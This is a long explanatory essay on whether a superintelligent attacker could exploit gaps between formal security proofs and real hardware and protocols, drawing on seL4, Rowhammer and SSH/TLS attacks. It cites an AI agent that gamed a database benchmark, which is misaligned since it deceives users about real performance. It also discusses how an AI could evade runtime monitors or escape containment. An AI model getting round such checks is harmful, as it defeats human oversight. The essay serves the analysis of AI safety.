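# Whether a superintelligent attacker would find gaps between security proofs and reality that people miss

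## What does a security proof guarantee, and what does it assume?

A security proof is a mathematical argument that a system, such as an encryption protocol or an operating system, resists a stated class of attacks. Computer scientists have written such proofs for about fifty years, and since 2009 they have produced them for a growing range of working software. A proof covers every case its premises allow, while a test covers only the cases somebody tried, so proofs appeal to people who worry about attackers much cleverer than today's. The extreme case is a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, including finding attacks. Even a superintelligence could not make a valid theorem false, but it might find a way in which the real machine differs from the one the theorem describes. People have already broken proven systems by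 exploiting such differences.

### The form of a security theorem

A security theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, no attacker in this class can do X." The adversary model defines the class by formally listing what the attacker can see, do and compute. A model for an encryption protocol might let the attacker read and alter every message on the network, limit the attacker's computing time, and omit access to the device's power supply. An assumption is a condition about the attacker, the hardware, the underlying software or the environment that the proof takes as given. The trusted computing base is the hardware, software and proof tools that must work correctly for the proof to apply, but that the proof does not check.

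Much of the trouble here comes from the word "secure", which has several meanings. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, distinguish three: a system can withstand the attacks that people actually carry out over some period, all possible attacks, or all attacks feasible for an attacker with specified powers. Proofs establish security against an attacker with specified powers, but many non-experts take this to mean security against all possible attacks. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words like "unhackable" or "bug free".

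seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart from one another. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, gave a machine-checked proof that its C code implements its specification. The project publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, and the list is instructive. The proof takes about 340 lines of ARM assembly code on trust, and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel up. It also requires that the hardware behave as the formal model predicts, and that no device other than the processor and its memory unit misuse direct access to memory. The confidentiality proof needs one more condition: the hardware model must capture every channel through which information can leak. The developers know this to be false. Their proof leaves out timing, which is a side channel, a leak through a physical effect that the model omits.

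Such lists of assumptions can shrink. In 2009 seL4's developers also had to trust the compiler, which turns C into machine code. They have since verified the machine code directly on some processors. *Granite* (2026) proves properties at a lower level, that of a processor's circuit design. Its trusted computing base no longer contains the circuit, but it does contain abstract models of the memory and the external world. seL4's developers concede that there will "always be some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world".

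A security proof narrows the places where a system can be attacked. Gerwin Klein, whom Murray and van Oorschot quote, explained in 2009 that the seL4 proof removes 7,500 lines of C from consideration and leaves the assumptions as the place to attack. This gives the defender less to inspect, but it also shows the attacker where to look.

### Four ways a proven system can fail

A proof error is a mistake in the reasoning, so that the theorem does not follow from its assumptions. For example, a proof might split messages into cases by length and omit the empty message. Computers are very good at checking proofs, so this failure is unlikely for a machine-checked theorem. seL4's developers tell anyone who is worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead.

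A specification error occurs when a proof is correct but the property it proves is not the one its users needed. Formal proofs, the seL4 project warns, "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built programs that check a solver's claim that a logical formula has no solution, and proved that whenever a checker accepts such a claim, the claim is true. That theorem would still hold for a checker with a hidden trigger that makes it reject valid claims, though nobody built one. A well-known attack on Wi-Fi in 2017 had a similar source. According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, the proven secrecy of the session key still held, but the proofs did not model when a device should install the key.

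A fault in the trusted computing base is a defect in something the proof relies on but does not check. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) assumes the Rust compiler is correct, so a compiler bug could turn verified source code into unsafe machine code.

A model-reality gap is a difference between a real system and its mathematical model that keeps a true theorem from protecting the system. For example, before the Spectre attack was published in January 2018, someone could have proved that a few lines of C access only certain parts of a processor's cache. Spectre showed that real processors also access other parts when they execute instructions speculatively.

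Faults in the trusted computing base overlap with gaps between model and reality, and seL4 is the best example. In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, a team finished a proof that the seL4 kernel blocks unwanted information flows between programs. The team cautioned that on some future processor the kernel might fail to clear a register it never reads, and that the proof could still hold. Murray and van Oorschot recount that within a month of this warning, Anna Lyons found a channel of this kind on the very processor for which the team had verified the kernel. When the kernel switched programs, it failed to clear a small piece of processor state, which one program could conceivably use to signal to another. This can be accurately described as either a bug in the kernel's handling of the hardware or a hole in the hardware model.

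An attacker can exploit either a faulty component or an incomplete model, but the two need different fixes. A workable way to tell them apart is to check whether the component violated its documentation. If it did, the trusted computing base was faulty and the component needs repair. If the component behaved normally but the model left that behaviour out, the model needs revising, and perhaps the proof does too.

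### Rowhammer

The standard example of a model-reality gap concerns computer memory. Nearly every proof about software relies on a simplified model of the machine in which writing to one memory cell changes only that cell. The main memory of almost all real computers is DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell and arranges the cells in rows. To read a byte, the chip "activates" the whole row, draining its cells into a buffer and then recharging them. Charge also leaks over time, so the chip refreshes every row, usually once every 64 milliseconds.

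Manufacturers kept making the cells smaller and packing them closer, until activating one row began to disturb the charge in the rows beside it. *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) summarises experiments that the group published in 2014. They wrote a short loop that reads two addresses in different rows of the same memory bank, flushes both from the processor's cache so that the next read must go to the chip, and repeats. The loop never writes to memory. After millions of rounds on one Intel machine, more than 11,000 bits in a module filled with zeros had turned into ones. A control loop read a single address, which lets the chip leave the row open, and no bits flipped. The flips were therefore caused by repeatedly opening and closing rows, not by reading itself.

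The team then tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers on a purpose-built rig. The errors appeared in 110 of them (85 per cent), including every module made in 2012 or 2013. The worst could produce up to 10 million errors in a 2-gigabyte module. As few as 139,000 activations of a row could cause an error. The rig activated a row every 55 nanoseconds, which allowed about 1.16 million activations between two refreshes, roughly eight times the number an attacker needed. Simple error-correcting memory was not a complete defence, because up to four bits could flip in one small block of data.

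Manufacturers shipped such chips partly because a test able to reveal every such error could take days or weeks. People who knew of the effect may also have regarded it as a reliability problem. Seaborn and Dullien (2015), on the blog of Google's security group Project Zero, observed that vendors had already put countermeasures into a new memory standard, but almost none of the public material discussed security.

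Seaborn and Dullien turned the effect into two working attacks. One broke out of Native Client, a sandbox that inspected a program's machine code before running it and allowed only safe instructions. The attacking program filled 250 megabytes with copies of a permitted jump instruction, hammered the memory, and looked for a useful bit flip. A single flipped bit could make the jump take its destination from a register that the inspection had not constrained. The inspection was correct, but the code changed afterwards without anyone writing to it.

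The other attack took over a Linux machine from an ordinary, unprivileged program. Operating systems keep page tables, records the processor uses to determine which physical memory each program may access, and store them in DRAM like other data. The program filled most of memory with page tables and hammered until a bit flip made one entry point to one of the program's own tables. The program could then edit its own permissions, and so read and write all of physical memory. Flips tend to recur in the same cells, so the attacker could find a suitable cell in advance. Of the 29 laptops tested, 15 showed bit flips, though the sample was too small to be representative.

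None of this refutes a proof. Murray and van Oorschot use Rowhammer to argue that an attack on a verified system leaves the theorem about the model true and undermines only the claim that the theorem describes the machine.

The gap has also been hard to close. *Retrospective* (Mutlu, 2023), a look back by one of the original authors, reports that memory vendors claimed their next generation of chips was free of Rowhammer, and that researchers refuted this in 2020 with a pattern that hammers many rows. By 2023, about 10,000 activations could be enough to flip a bit on the newest unprotected chips, and no fix was both efficient and completely secure. *GPUThor* (2026) extends the attack to graphics processors that have error-correcting memory.

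Critics of "provably safe" AI use this example. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, cites Rowhammer to show that proofs about ideal transistors need not hold for real ones. The page describes an attacker changing the neighbouring cells, but the 2014 experiments showed that reading them is enough, which makes the point stronger. Still, one broken abstraction does not show that all abstractions are breakable, and much depends on what kind of assumption a proof needs.

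### Ranking the assumptions

Assumptions differ in what would have to be false for them to fail.

| Assumption | It fails if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical conjecture | a method exists that nobody has found | No fast way to factor large numbers exists |
| Software layer | unverified code contains a bug | The compiler translates the program faithfully |
| Component behaviour | a manufactured part does something its description omits | Writing to one memory cell changes only that cell |
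| Law of physics | a known physical law is wrong | No signal travels faster than light |

The list of assumptions runs from those an attacker might overturn by reasoning alone to those no attacker can influence. Bugs in unverified code are far more common than failures of well-studied conjectures, but conjectures come earlier in the list because an attacker needs only an idea to defeat one. Software is a finite text, so a defender can in principle prove it correct and remove it from the list, as the seL4 team did with the compiler. Assumptions about component behaviour are harder to remove because the defender must rely on measurements, which cover only the parts and conditions tested.

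A physics-level assumption fails only if a known law of physics is wrong, but a real device seldom relies on the law alone. For example, a device that uses the speed of light as a guarantee has to measure time, so the guarantee also depends on its clock. Whether engineers can make this reliance on components small enough depends on the particular device.

### Can anyone certify that no gap remains?

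In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that in general nobody can. They write about software made by AI agents, but their scheme applies to any proof. Developers write down requirements R, which approximate what the people concerned want (the intent, I), and a model M, which approximates the real world W. An evaluator, such as a test suite or a proof checker, then decides whether the program satisfies R under M.

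The requirement gap is the difference between the stated requirements (R) and what people intend (I). The model gap is the difference between the model (M) and the real world (W). The evaluation gap arises when the evaluator accepts a program that violates R in some case M allows. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent asked to speed up a database achieved a sixfold speedup by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. There was a requirement gap because the requirements did not include keeping whatever users put in the database, and a model gap because real values are not predictable like the benchmark's.

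In the terms used above, a specification error is a requirement gap and a proof error is an evaluation gap. A fault in the trusted computing base creates an evaluation gap if it is in the proof checker and a model gap if it is in the hardware. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap, provided the proof tools work.

They argue that the requirement gap is hard to certify because intent is partly tacit. People can recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can state the rule against it, and they revise what they want as they watch a system run. It is also impossible to collect a judgement on every possible execution.

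The argument about the model gap is closer to logic. Proving that the gap is closed would require showing that M omits nothing that matters, and reasoning inside M cannot show what M omits. Adding detail produces a larger model with the same problem. Testing in the real world avoids this, but there are too many conditions to test them all, many are too slow or dangerous to test, and the world changes after the test.

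This last consideration matters less for a sealed device with one fixed job. But Rowhammer did not depend on a changing world, because the weakness was in the chips when they left the factory. The regress is the stronger part of the case, but its conclusion is only that no one can certify a model as complete. A given model may still omit nothing an attacker could use, and the argument does not establish how many usable gaps a careful design leaves or how hard they are to find.

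Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions where intent and world both have fixed bounds, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. The requirement is that the output equal (x + y) mod 256, and the model lists every pair of inputs under fixed Boolean rules, so both gaps can be certified closed for that property. But those rules describe only an ideal adder. They leave out timing, power use, temperature tolerance and fault behaviour such as Rowhammer. Krentsel and colleagues note that each of these would need an extended model with possible gaps of its own.

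## Why might a superintelligence find gaps that people miss?

The fear that a superintelligence would break proven systems needs more than the observation that nobody can certify a model as complete. It also relies on the history of attacks, and on a claim about why people were slow to find them. Reconstructed from several writers, the argument runs:

1. Proofs about physical systems leave model-reality gaps.
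2. People found the known gaps only after years.
3. The delay came from human limits, such as too few experts with too little time, which a superintelligence would not share.
4. A superintelligence would therefore find gaps and use them before anyone closed them.

The last step also depends on the attacker being able to reach the gaps and use them before defenders close them. Seaborn and Dullien's Rowhammer attacks, for example, required a program running on the victim's machine. Defenders might also have AI as capable as the attacker's.

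### A weak conclusion and a strong one

If real systems contain undiscovered gaps, a superintelligence would, almost by definition, find some of them sooner than people would. This conclusion is weak, but it matters in practice because a defender could no longer count on years passing between a proof and the first successful attack.

The four steps do not establish the strong conclusion that no proof about a physical system would hold against a superintelligence. Even if proofs usually leave gaps, one carefully designed device might have none that any attacker could use, however intelligent. We can't settle the question from past cases, because the known gaps all come from systems that had them. If a proven system has gone unbroken for twenty years, it may have no usable gap, or it may have one that nobody has found.

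An intermediate position is that nobody could be confident that any particular proven system would hold. This is a claim about what people know, and it is enough to worry someone deciding whether to rely on a proof to guard against a dangerous machine.

### Attacks that nobody would recognise

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares endorse the first step on the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies their book. They cite a 1921 lecture in which Einstein said that the laws of mathematics are uncertain so far as they refer to reality. They argue that a proof about an AI's behaviour in the real world is "not guaranteed to govern the AI's actual behavior", because people might be wrong about how the world works.

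"Not guaranteed to govern" is a weaker claim than "will fail to govern", and Yudkowsky and Soares do not need the stronger one. They argue against building a superintelligence because they think it would go wrong by default, and they compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff rather than a car with faulty seatbelts. They do not ask anyone to wait for a proof that a superintelligence will be good, which they think is probably impossible even in principle and probably not worth pursuing anyway.

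An older idea of Yudkowsky's gives a reason to expect a smarter attacker to find what people miss. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, begins with the chess computer Deep Blue. Only someone who could play as well as Deep Blue could predict its exact moves. But chess players know all the rules, so they can usually work out afterwards why a move was good.

"Strong cognitive uncontainability" goes further. An agent has it when it knows facts that people don't, and can use them in strategies that people wouldn't recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance. Arbital's example is somebody in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to bring in cool water from the river. But they wouldn't know the facts that explain how an air conditioner works, so an unexplained sketch of one would give them no reason to think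 it would cool the house.

Reviewers of a security proof try to imagine attacks and check whether the proof's model covers them. Against a strongly uncontainable attacker, they might think of the winning attack and still dismiss it as harmless.

Rowhammer is a poor example of an air-conditioner case, because engineers could explain it with physics they already knew. In a true case, the attacker would have to know a law of physics that nobody else knew, or at least an effect in the device that nobody else had measured. An unmeasured effect is much more plausible, because designers can know the laws that govern silicon without knowing everything a particular chip does.

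Arbital also makes an exception for domains narrow enough to search exhaustively, where greater intelligence may not help. For example, a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But a computer playing the game is part of the real world, so the exception no longer applies if it can turn some of its transistors into a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

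Yudkowsky's entry *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to human intelligence, if it meets two conditions. Its possible strategies are too many and too irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and people cannot easily use its known mechanics to place absolute bounds on what can happen. Yudkowsky advises designers to assume an intelligence that could exploit "the tiniest loophole" in their reasoning, and to flag every point where they rely on a domain being narrow.

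The second condition gives defenders an alternative to searching all the strategies, which nobody can do. If a physical law caps what any strategy can achieve, they can rely on that limit instead.

The same entry mentions an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, which formed a radio from transistors as part of a clock circuit, though such an algorithm has no understanding of radio. More generally, according to Arbital, a system less competent than people overall can still surprise them by searching where they don't. Attackers well short of superintelligence may therefore be able to find some gaps through broad search alone.

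### The same fear, with different advice

In 2013, Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, which opens with Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption system. Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages only by factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the attacker's job became much easier if they could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing, a possibility Rabin's adversary model had left out. Rivest found this gap quickly, so it is an exception to the claim that people take years.

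MIRI nevertheless wanted the builders of advanced AI to prove their systems correct. It advised that a system definitely wouldn't work without such a proof and might work with one.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro fear the same flaw-finding adversary and go further in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and expect it to lead to superintelligence. If no proof exists that a system is safe, they think malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit its vulnerabilities. They conclude that people should build only on proofs.

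Tegmark and Omohundro argue that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". They propose computer hardware that would run only programs with a proof that they obey the hardware's rules. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because a proof is easy to check even when it is hard to find. One existing checker is about 300 lines long. People would remain in charge of the specification, and no AI would write the checker. DNA synthesisers, drones and other dangerous devices would also require proofs before acting.

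In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes guardrails as attempts to prevent harm and says that "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent adversary. He wants a proof that the harm is impossible according to the laws of physics.

The two camps agree about systems without proofs, but disagree about whether people can model a physical system well enough for a proof about the model to hold for the system. Tegmark and Omohundro believe they can, although their list of open problems shows how much work remains. They ask researchers to find a way to bound the error from treating a physical system as a computation. They also want proofs that a device's sensors would detect every physically possible attack. One attack they cite hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's intended logic would not cover the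 capacitor.

### Does a missing proof imply a flaw?

Tegmark and Omohundro support their advice with Gödel's completeness theorem, a result about first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics. Let *T* be a set of axioms and φ a statement. If φ is true in every structure that satisfies *T*, then a proof of φ from *T* exists. Equivalently, if no proof exists, then some structure satisfies every axiom in *T* and yet makes φ false. (Logicians call such a structure a "model", which invites confusion with the mathematical model of a device.)

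Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, because even the largest computers have only finitely many states. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way.

The trouble is that the theorem promises only that some structure violates φ, and the real device may be a different one. Imagine an electronic lock with a three-bit register, which can hold any number from 0 to 7, and three axioms:

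- The lock opens exactly when the register holds 7.
- The register changes only when a program writes to it.
- No program that runs on the lock ever writes to it.

Nobody can prove from these three axioms that the lock stays shut, because they do not specify what the register holds at the start. A lock whose register starts at 7 satisfies all three and opens at once. But if the real lock's circuitry always sets the register to 0 when the power comes on, no attacker can use this violation. In that case, the lack of a proof is due to a gap in the axioms rather than a flaw in the device.

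If we add a fourth axiom, that the register starts at 0, we can prove in one line that it never holds 7, since nothing changes it. The proof is valid, but if the register is in ordinary DRAM, the Rowhammer effect might flip its bits from 000 to 111, and the lock would open. The second axiom is false for that lock, and we couldn't learn that from the proof. A valid proof is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a device to be safe.

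The appeal to finite states helps in one case, when the axioms describe every state and transition of a single finite machine. A computer could then, in principle, search all the states. The search would either reach an unsafe state or finish without finding one, and then its record would be a proof of safety. So if no proof exists, the machine can reach an unsafe state. But a machine with one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion states. Nobody can search that many, so designers hardly ever know that no proof exists, only that nobody has found one. Even a complete search would cover only the machine the axioms describe, and the manufactured machine may differ from it.

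Finiteness also causes a difficulty within logic, because the completeness theorem covers infinite structures as well as finite ones. For example, the statement that a function reaches every state if it never sends two states to the same state is true in every finite structure but false in some infinite ones (adding 1 to each whole number never reaches 0), so logic alone cannot prove it. Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no proof system can prove exactly the statements that are true in all finite structures. *(AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses this theorem to argue that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AGI over all finite hardware configurations while being infallible, complete and tractable.

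That result need not be a problem for someone protecting a single device, because an axiom that fixes the number of states makes exhaustive search possible again in principle. Other impossibility results have a similar limit. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, answers a paper that used computability theory to argue that nobody can show a superintelligent AI to be safe. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that decides such questions for every program, but people can still prove things about a particular one, such as a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Gaps between model and reality are a separate worry, which would remain even if every question about programs were decidable.

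The completeness theorem therefore supports less than Tegmark and Omohundro want it to. Without a proof, designers lack assurance, and a capable attacker has a large space to search. That is a good reason to want proofs, but it does not show that a property proved of a hardware description will hold for the hardware itself.

### Objections that do not depend on a clever attacker

Other critics doubt that useful proofs about the physical world are available, whoever the attacker is. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the rover *Perseverance*, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified software on the lander, but their guarantee covered only bugs in the programs, not whether the landing would succeed or a transistor would fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes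 about 20 per cent of the failure risk to software, so even perfect verification would have left the other 80 per cent. Dickson adds that proofs about physical outcomes would be worth a great deal of money, so their absence suggests that they are very hard to produce.

Biological systems are even harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that will not synthesise dangerous DNA. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. Dickson accepts that more capable AI will find proofs, but sees little sign that it will soon supply the models and measurements those proofs need.

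Dickson's most important point for security is that even a perfect proof describes a design, and a buyer still needs to know that their own machine matches it, with no back doors or manufacturing defects. Checking could mean taking the machine apart, and the access needed for that creates new security risks.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, makes a more general complaint in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He sees substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. Whoever proves a system safe relative to a world model must still convince others that the model matches the world, so he says the proof hasn't solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". He likes formal verification as one method among several, but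 would rather people asked directly what could go wrong and why.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, is the best-developed reply. It proposes AI systems with a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the system against both. One of its examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The synthesiser could check each order against a list, without simulating a human body. But Tegmark and Omohundro had themselves raised the harder task of proving that a design won't harm people, when they wrote of an AI that would reject designs unless they were "provably safe for humans". With the list, the people who compile it must still decide what is harmful, so in this case Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved.

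Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general complaint by arguing that any strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least states them. This is a good answer to someone who recommends a different method. Hatfield-Dodds's direct threat modelling, for example, depends on a list of threats that could be incomplete. But the argument does not show that a proven system would survive a superintelligence, which could exploit a false belief even if every other method has the same weakness.

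Moving a problem can also be worth the effort, as it was for seL4, where the proof left people much less to inspect.

If Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are right, the first step of the argument is very well supported, but superintelligence matters less to it, because ordinary attackers could exploit gaps as large as the ones they describe. Such gaps could also cause failures by chance, without any attack.

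### What if the world model is wrong?

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for imperfect world models, and rank possible models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 has a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 2 uses machine learning to generate causal models, which people test against existing scientific ones. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model. Level 5 uses no model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world.

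Level 4 bears most directly on Rowhammer. It requires a formal proof that the model is a "sound abstraction" of the laws of physics. This means that whenever the device can physically go from one state to another in one step, the model must allow the same step between its own descriptions of those states. The model may also allow steps that never happen. The usual model of computer memory fails this test because it omits Rowhammer's bit flips.

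Dalrymple and colleagues admit that producing and verifying such models would take immense computation. They suggest building them in layers, just as scientists describe fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. They would also require the device to stay within conditions where current physics is known to be accurate, though critics dispute how much can be achieved with known physics. Even with perfect laws, the proof would need a correct description of the particular chip, including how its atoms are arranged, which can't be derived from the laws alone.

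David Dalrymple hopes for even more. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a 2023 paper for the British government research funder ARIA, he predicts that people will eventually build models that "comprehensively capture" the physical phenomena on which human flourishing depends. Even if such a model existed, people might be unable to certify that it was comprehensive, which is the difficulty Krentsel and colleagues raise.

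Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people and other very complex systems nondeterministically. The model specifies a set of possible behaviours rather than predicting one, and the verifier must show that the system is safe under all of them. This handles uncertainty about things the modeller thought to include, but omitted effects are harder to handle. A memory model might allow a cell to take any value after a write and still leave out any effect on the cells beside it. If the modeller allows any cell to change at any time, the model covers Rowhammer, but almost no program is provably safe in it. A useful model has to lie somewhere between these, for example by limiting how many bits can flip in one block. That limit is an assumption about a component, and the attacker can look for a way to exceed it.

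Dalrymple and colleagues also calculate how likely a system is to be safe in reality when a proof shows that it is safe in a model for *n* steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent for a thousand steps but only about 37 per cent for a million.

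ε is hard to find. An engineer might estimate it by running the device normally and counting how often the model's predictions fail, but an attacker would look for steps that make them fail. A Rowhammer program, for example, spends most of its time repeatedly accessing the same rows of memory, which ordinary programs rarely do. An error rate measured in normal use is therefore almost no guide to how often the predictions would fail under attack. For the formula to be useful against a superintelligence, ε would have to hold for whatever steps the superintelligence chose, and establishing that is most of the original problem.

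An attacker and a defender need different models of the world. An attacker can succeed by understanding one weakness very well, whereas the defender's model must cover every weakness the attacker could reach. This difference weakens Dalrymple and colleagues' reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They say the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably, and argue that if the world is predictable enough for that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. An AI's success in planning would show that the attacker's kind of model is possible, but the defender's kind might still not be.

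Their last safeguard is a monitor that disables the AI or hands control to a simpler backup if observations depart from the model's predictions while the system runs. They also suggest approving the AI for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. Monitoring can catch gaps that nobody anticipated if the departure is visible before the damage is done. An attacker who understood the monitor would look for an attack that caused no visible departure before the damage, or one that altered the monitor's own memory.

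## How long did people take to find gaps in proven systems?

The second step of the argument is that people took years to find the gaps in proven systems. Network encryption is a good test of this because researchers publish both the proofs and the attacks in dated papers. In the five cases below with a clear starting date, people took from about one year to twelve years to find the gap.

### SSH in 2009

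Administrators use SSH (Secure Shell) to log in to remote servers. Once the client and server share secret keys, SSH cuts their traffic into packets and encrypts each one. It also attaches a message authentication code (MAC) to each packet. This is a short tag that only someone with the key can compute, and it lets the receiver detect changes.

In *Breaking and provably repairing the SSH authenticated encryption scheme*, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) found SSH's encryption scheme insecure by the standards of modern cryptography. They proposed several modified versions and proved that these protect the privacy and integrity of messages, even against an attacker who can submit altered packets to the receiver.

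One modified version kept a common method of encryption called cipher block chaining (CBC), which combines each block of the message with the previous encrypted block before enciphering it. Let *F* be the cipher under the secret key, pᵢ a block of the message and cᵢ the same block encrypted. Then

cᵢ = F(cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ pᵢ), and so pᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ F⁻¹(cᵢ),

where ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ.

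The 2002 model treats decryption as a single step, in which the receiver takes a whole packet and returns either the message or one standard error. A real SSH server receives data in pieces. The first four bytes of a packet hold its length, a field the model leaves out. SSH encrypts those bytes too, so the server can't tell where the packet ends until it has decrypted the first block.

In 2009, *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, by Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, showed how to exploit the missing field. The attacker records an encrypted block and later sends it to the server as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts it, reads the first 32 bits as a length, and waits for that much data. The attacker sends random blocks one at a time until the server checks the MAC and reports a failure. The amount of data sent reveals the length. The attacker has seen the encrypted blocks that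 preceded the recorded block on both occasions, and can use the equation above to convert the length into the first 32 bits of the original message block.

The attack rarely worked on any one attempt because OpenSSH, the most widely used implementation, dropped the connection unless the length was plausible. An attacker would recover 32 bits about once in 262,000 attempts, or 14 bits about once in 16,000 with an easier version. Against an unmodified server, Albrecht and colleagues recovered 14 bits several times but never 32 bits in the time they had. An attacker could do better against a client that reconnects automatically and sends the same password each time.

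The proven CBC version would have been at least as vulnerable as the one in use. If someone had built it into OpenSSH in the obvious way, an attacker could have told two chosen messages apart every time.

Bellare and colleagues presented their proof in November 2002. A British government agency published a warning about the attack on 14 November 2008, and the paper followed in 2009, so the delay was six or seven years.

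OpenSSH's first repair made two of the server's errors look alike, which stopped the 14-bit attack but not the 32-bit one. Version 5.2 added further countermeasures and made counter mode the preferred method, another of those that Bellare and colleagues had proved secure. In a draft standard recommending new encryption methods for SSH, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) had told implementers that these would "provably resist" several classes of attack. Counter mode did resist the 2009 attack, but the proof hadn't shown that it would, because its model left out the features the attack used. In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, Paterson and Watson (2010) proved counter mode secure in a wider model, where data arrives in fragments and its encrypted length field controls decryption.

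The repair for CBC also had a gap. In 2016, *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, by Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, showed that an attacker who could no longer count bytes could time the server's MAC calculation instead. OpenSSH addressed this in August 2016. Many machines never received even the first repair. A scan in late 2015 found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the original attack, and 886,449 servers running a smaller program, Dropbear, vulnerable to a variant of it.

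### SSH again in 2023

The 2016 paper also proved the security of three newer ways of encrypting SSH traffic. In *Terrapin Attack*, Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023) broke the integrity of two of them, ChaCha20-Poly1305 and encrypt-then-MAC.

The client and server each count the packets they send and receive. They include the count in the MAC but never transmit it, so if an attacker deletes a packet, the counts disagree and the next MAC check fails. The proofs assumed that both counts are 0 when encryption begins. In real SSH, the counts start at 0 when the connection opens and include the packets from the unencrypted exchange that sets up the keys.

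An attacker who controls the network can therefore insert a message during that exchange that the client is required to ignore but still counts, which makes the client's count one too high. The attacker then deletes the first encrypted packet from the server, so the counts match again and the client accepts the second packet as though it were the first. The attacker learns no keys, but the deleted packet may be the one that lists the server's optional features, and removing it could switch off a new defence against keystroke-timing attacks. Bäumer and colleagues scanned SSH servers and found that 71.6 per cent supported a vulnerable mode.

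The attack became public on 18 December 2023, seven years after the proof. Readers of the 2016 paper could hardly have spotted the false assumption, because the paper left out the pseudocode that contained it. Bäumer and colleagues found the same assumption in earlier work by Bellare and colleagues, so the delay would be 21 years if counted from that work.

OpenSSH proposed a fix that resets the counts when encryption begins and forbids stray messages before then. By February 2024, 28 of the 33 vendors the researchers contacted had published patches.

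The attack did not work on some modes, but nobody knew whether those modes were secure. In *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026) built a model in which the attacker can set the counts. They considered three kinds of attacker: those who see only encrypted traffic, those who also know the messages, and those who choose the messages. The AES-GCM mode is secure against all three. SSH's original use of CBC is secure against the first two, but while working out its limits, Schwenk and colleagues found a new attack that works if the attacker can choose the messages.

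### TLS

TLS, and SSL before it, protects web traffic. For many years it usually computed a MAC on the message and then encrypted the message and MAC together, an order called authenticate-then-encrypt. Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, proved that this order isn't safe in general. He constructed an encryption function that keeps messages perfectly secret on its own, but lets an active attacker discover passwords when combined with any MAC in this way. He also proved that the order is secure if the encryption uses CBC or a stream cipher, and he concluded that the implementations then in use were safe.

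Krawczyk called that conclusion fragile because a harmless-looking change to the encryption, such as encoding the data first, could invalidate it. TLS already included such a step. CBC needs a whole number of blocks, so TLS added padding after computing the MAC, using one byte with the value 1, two bytes with the value 2, and so on. The receiver had to remove the padding before checking the MAC. In Krawczyk's model, the attacker never finds out whether the padding was valid.

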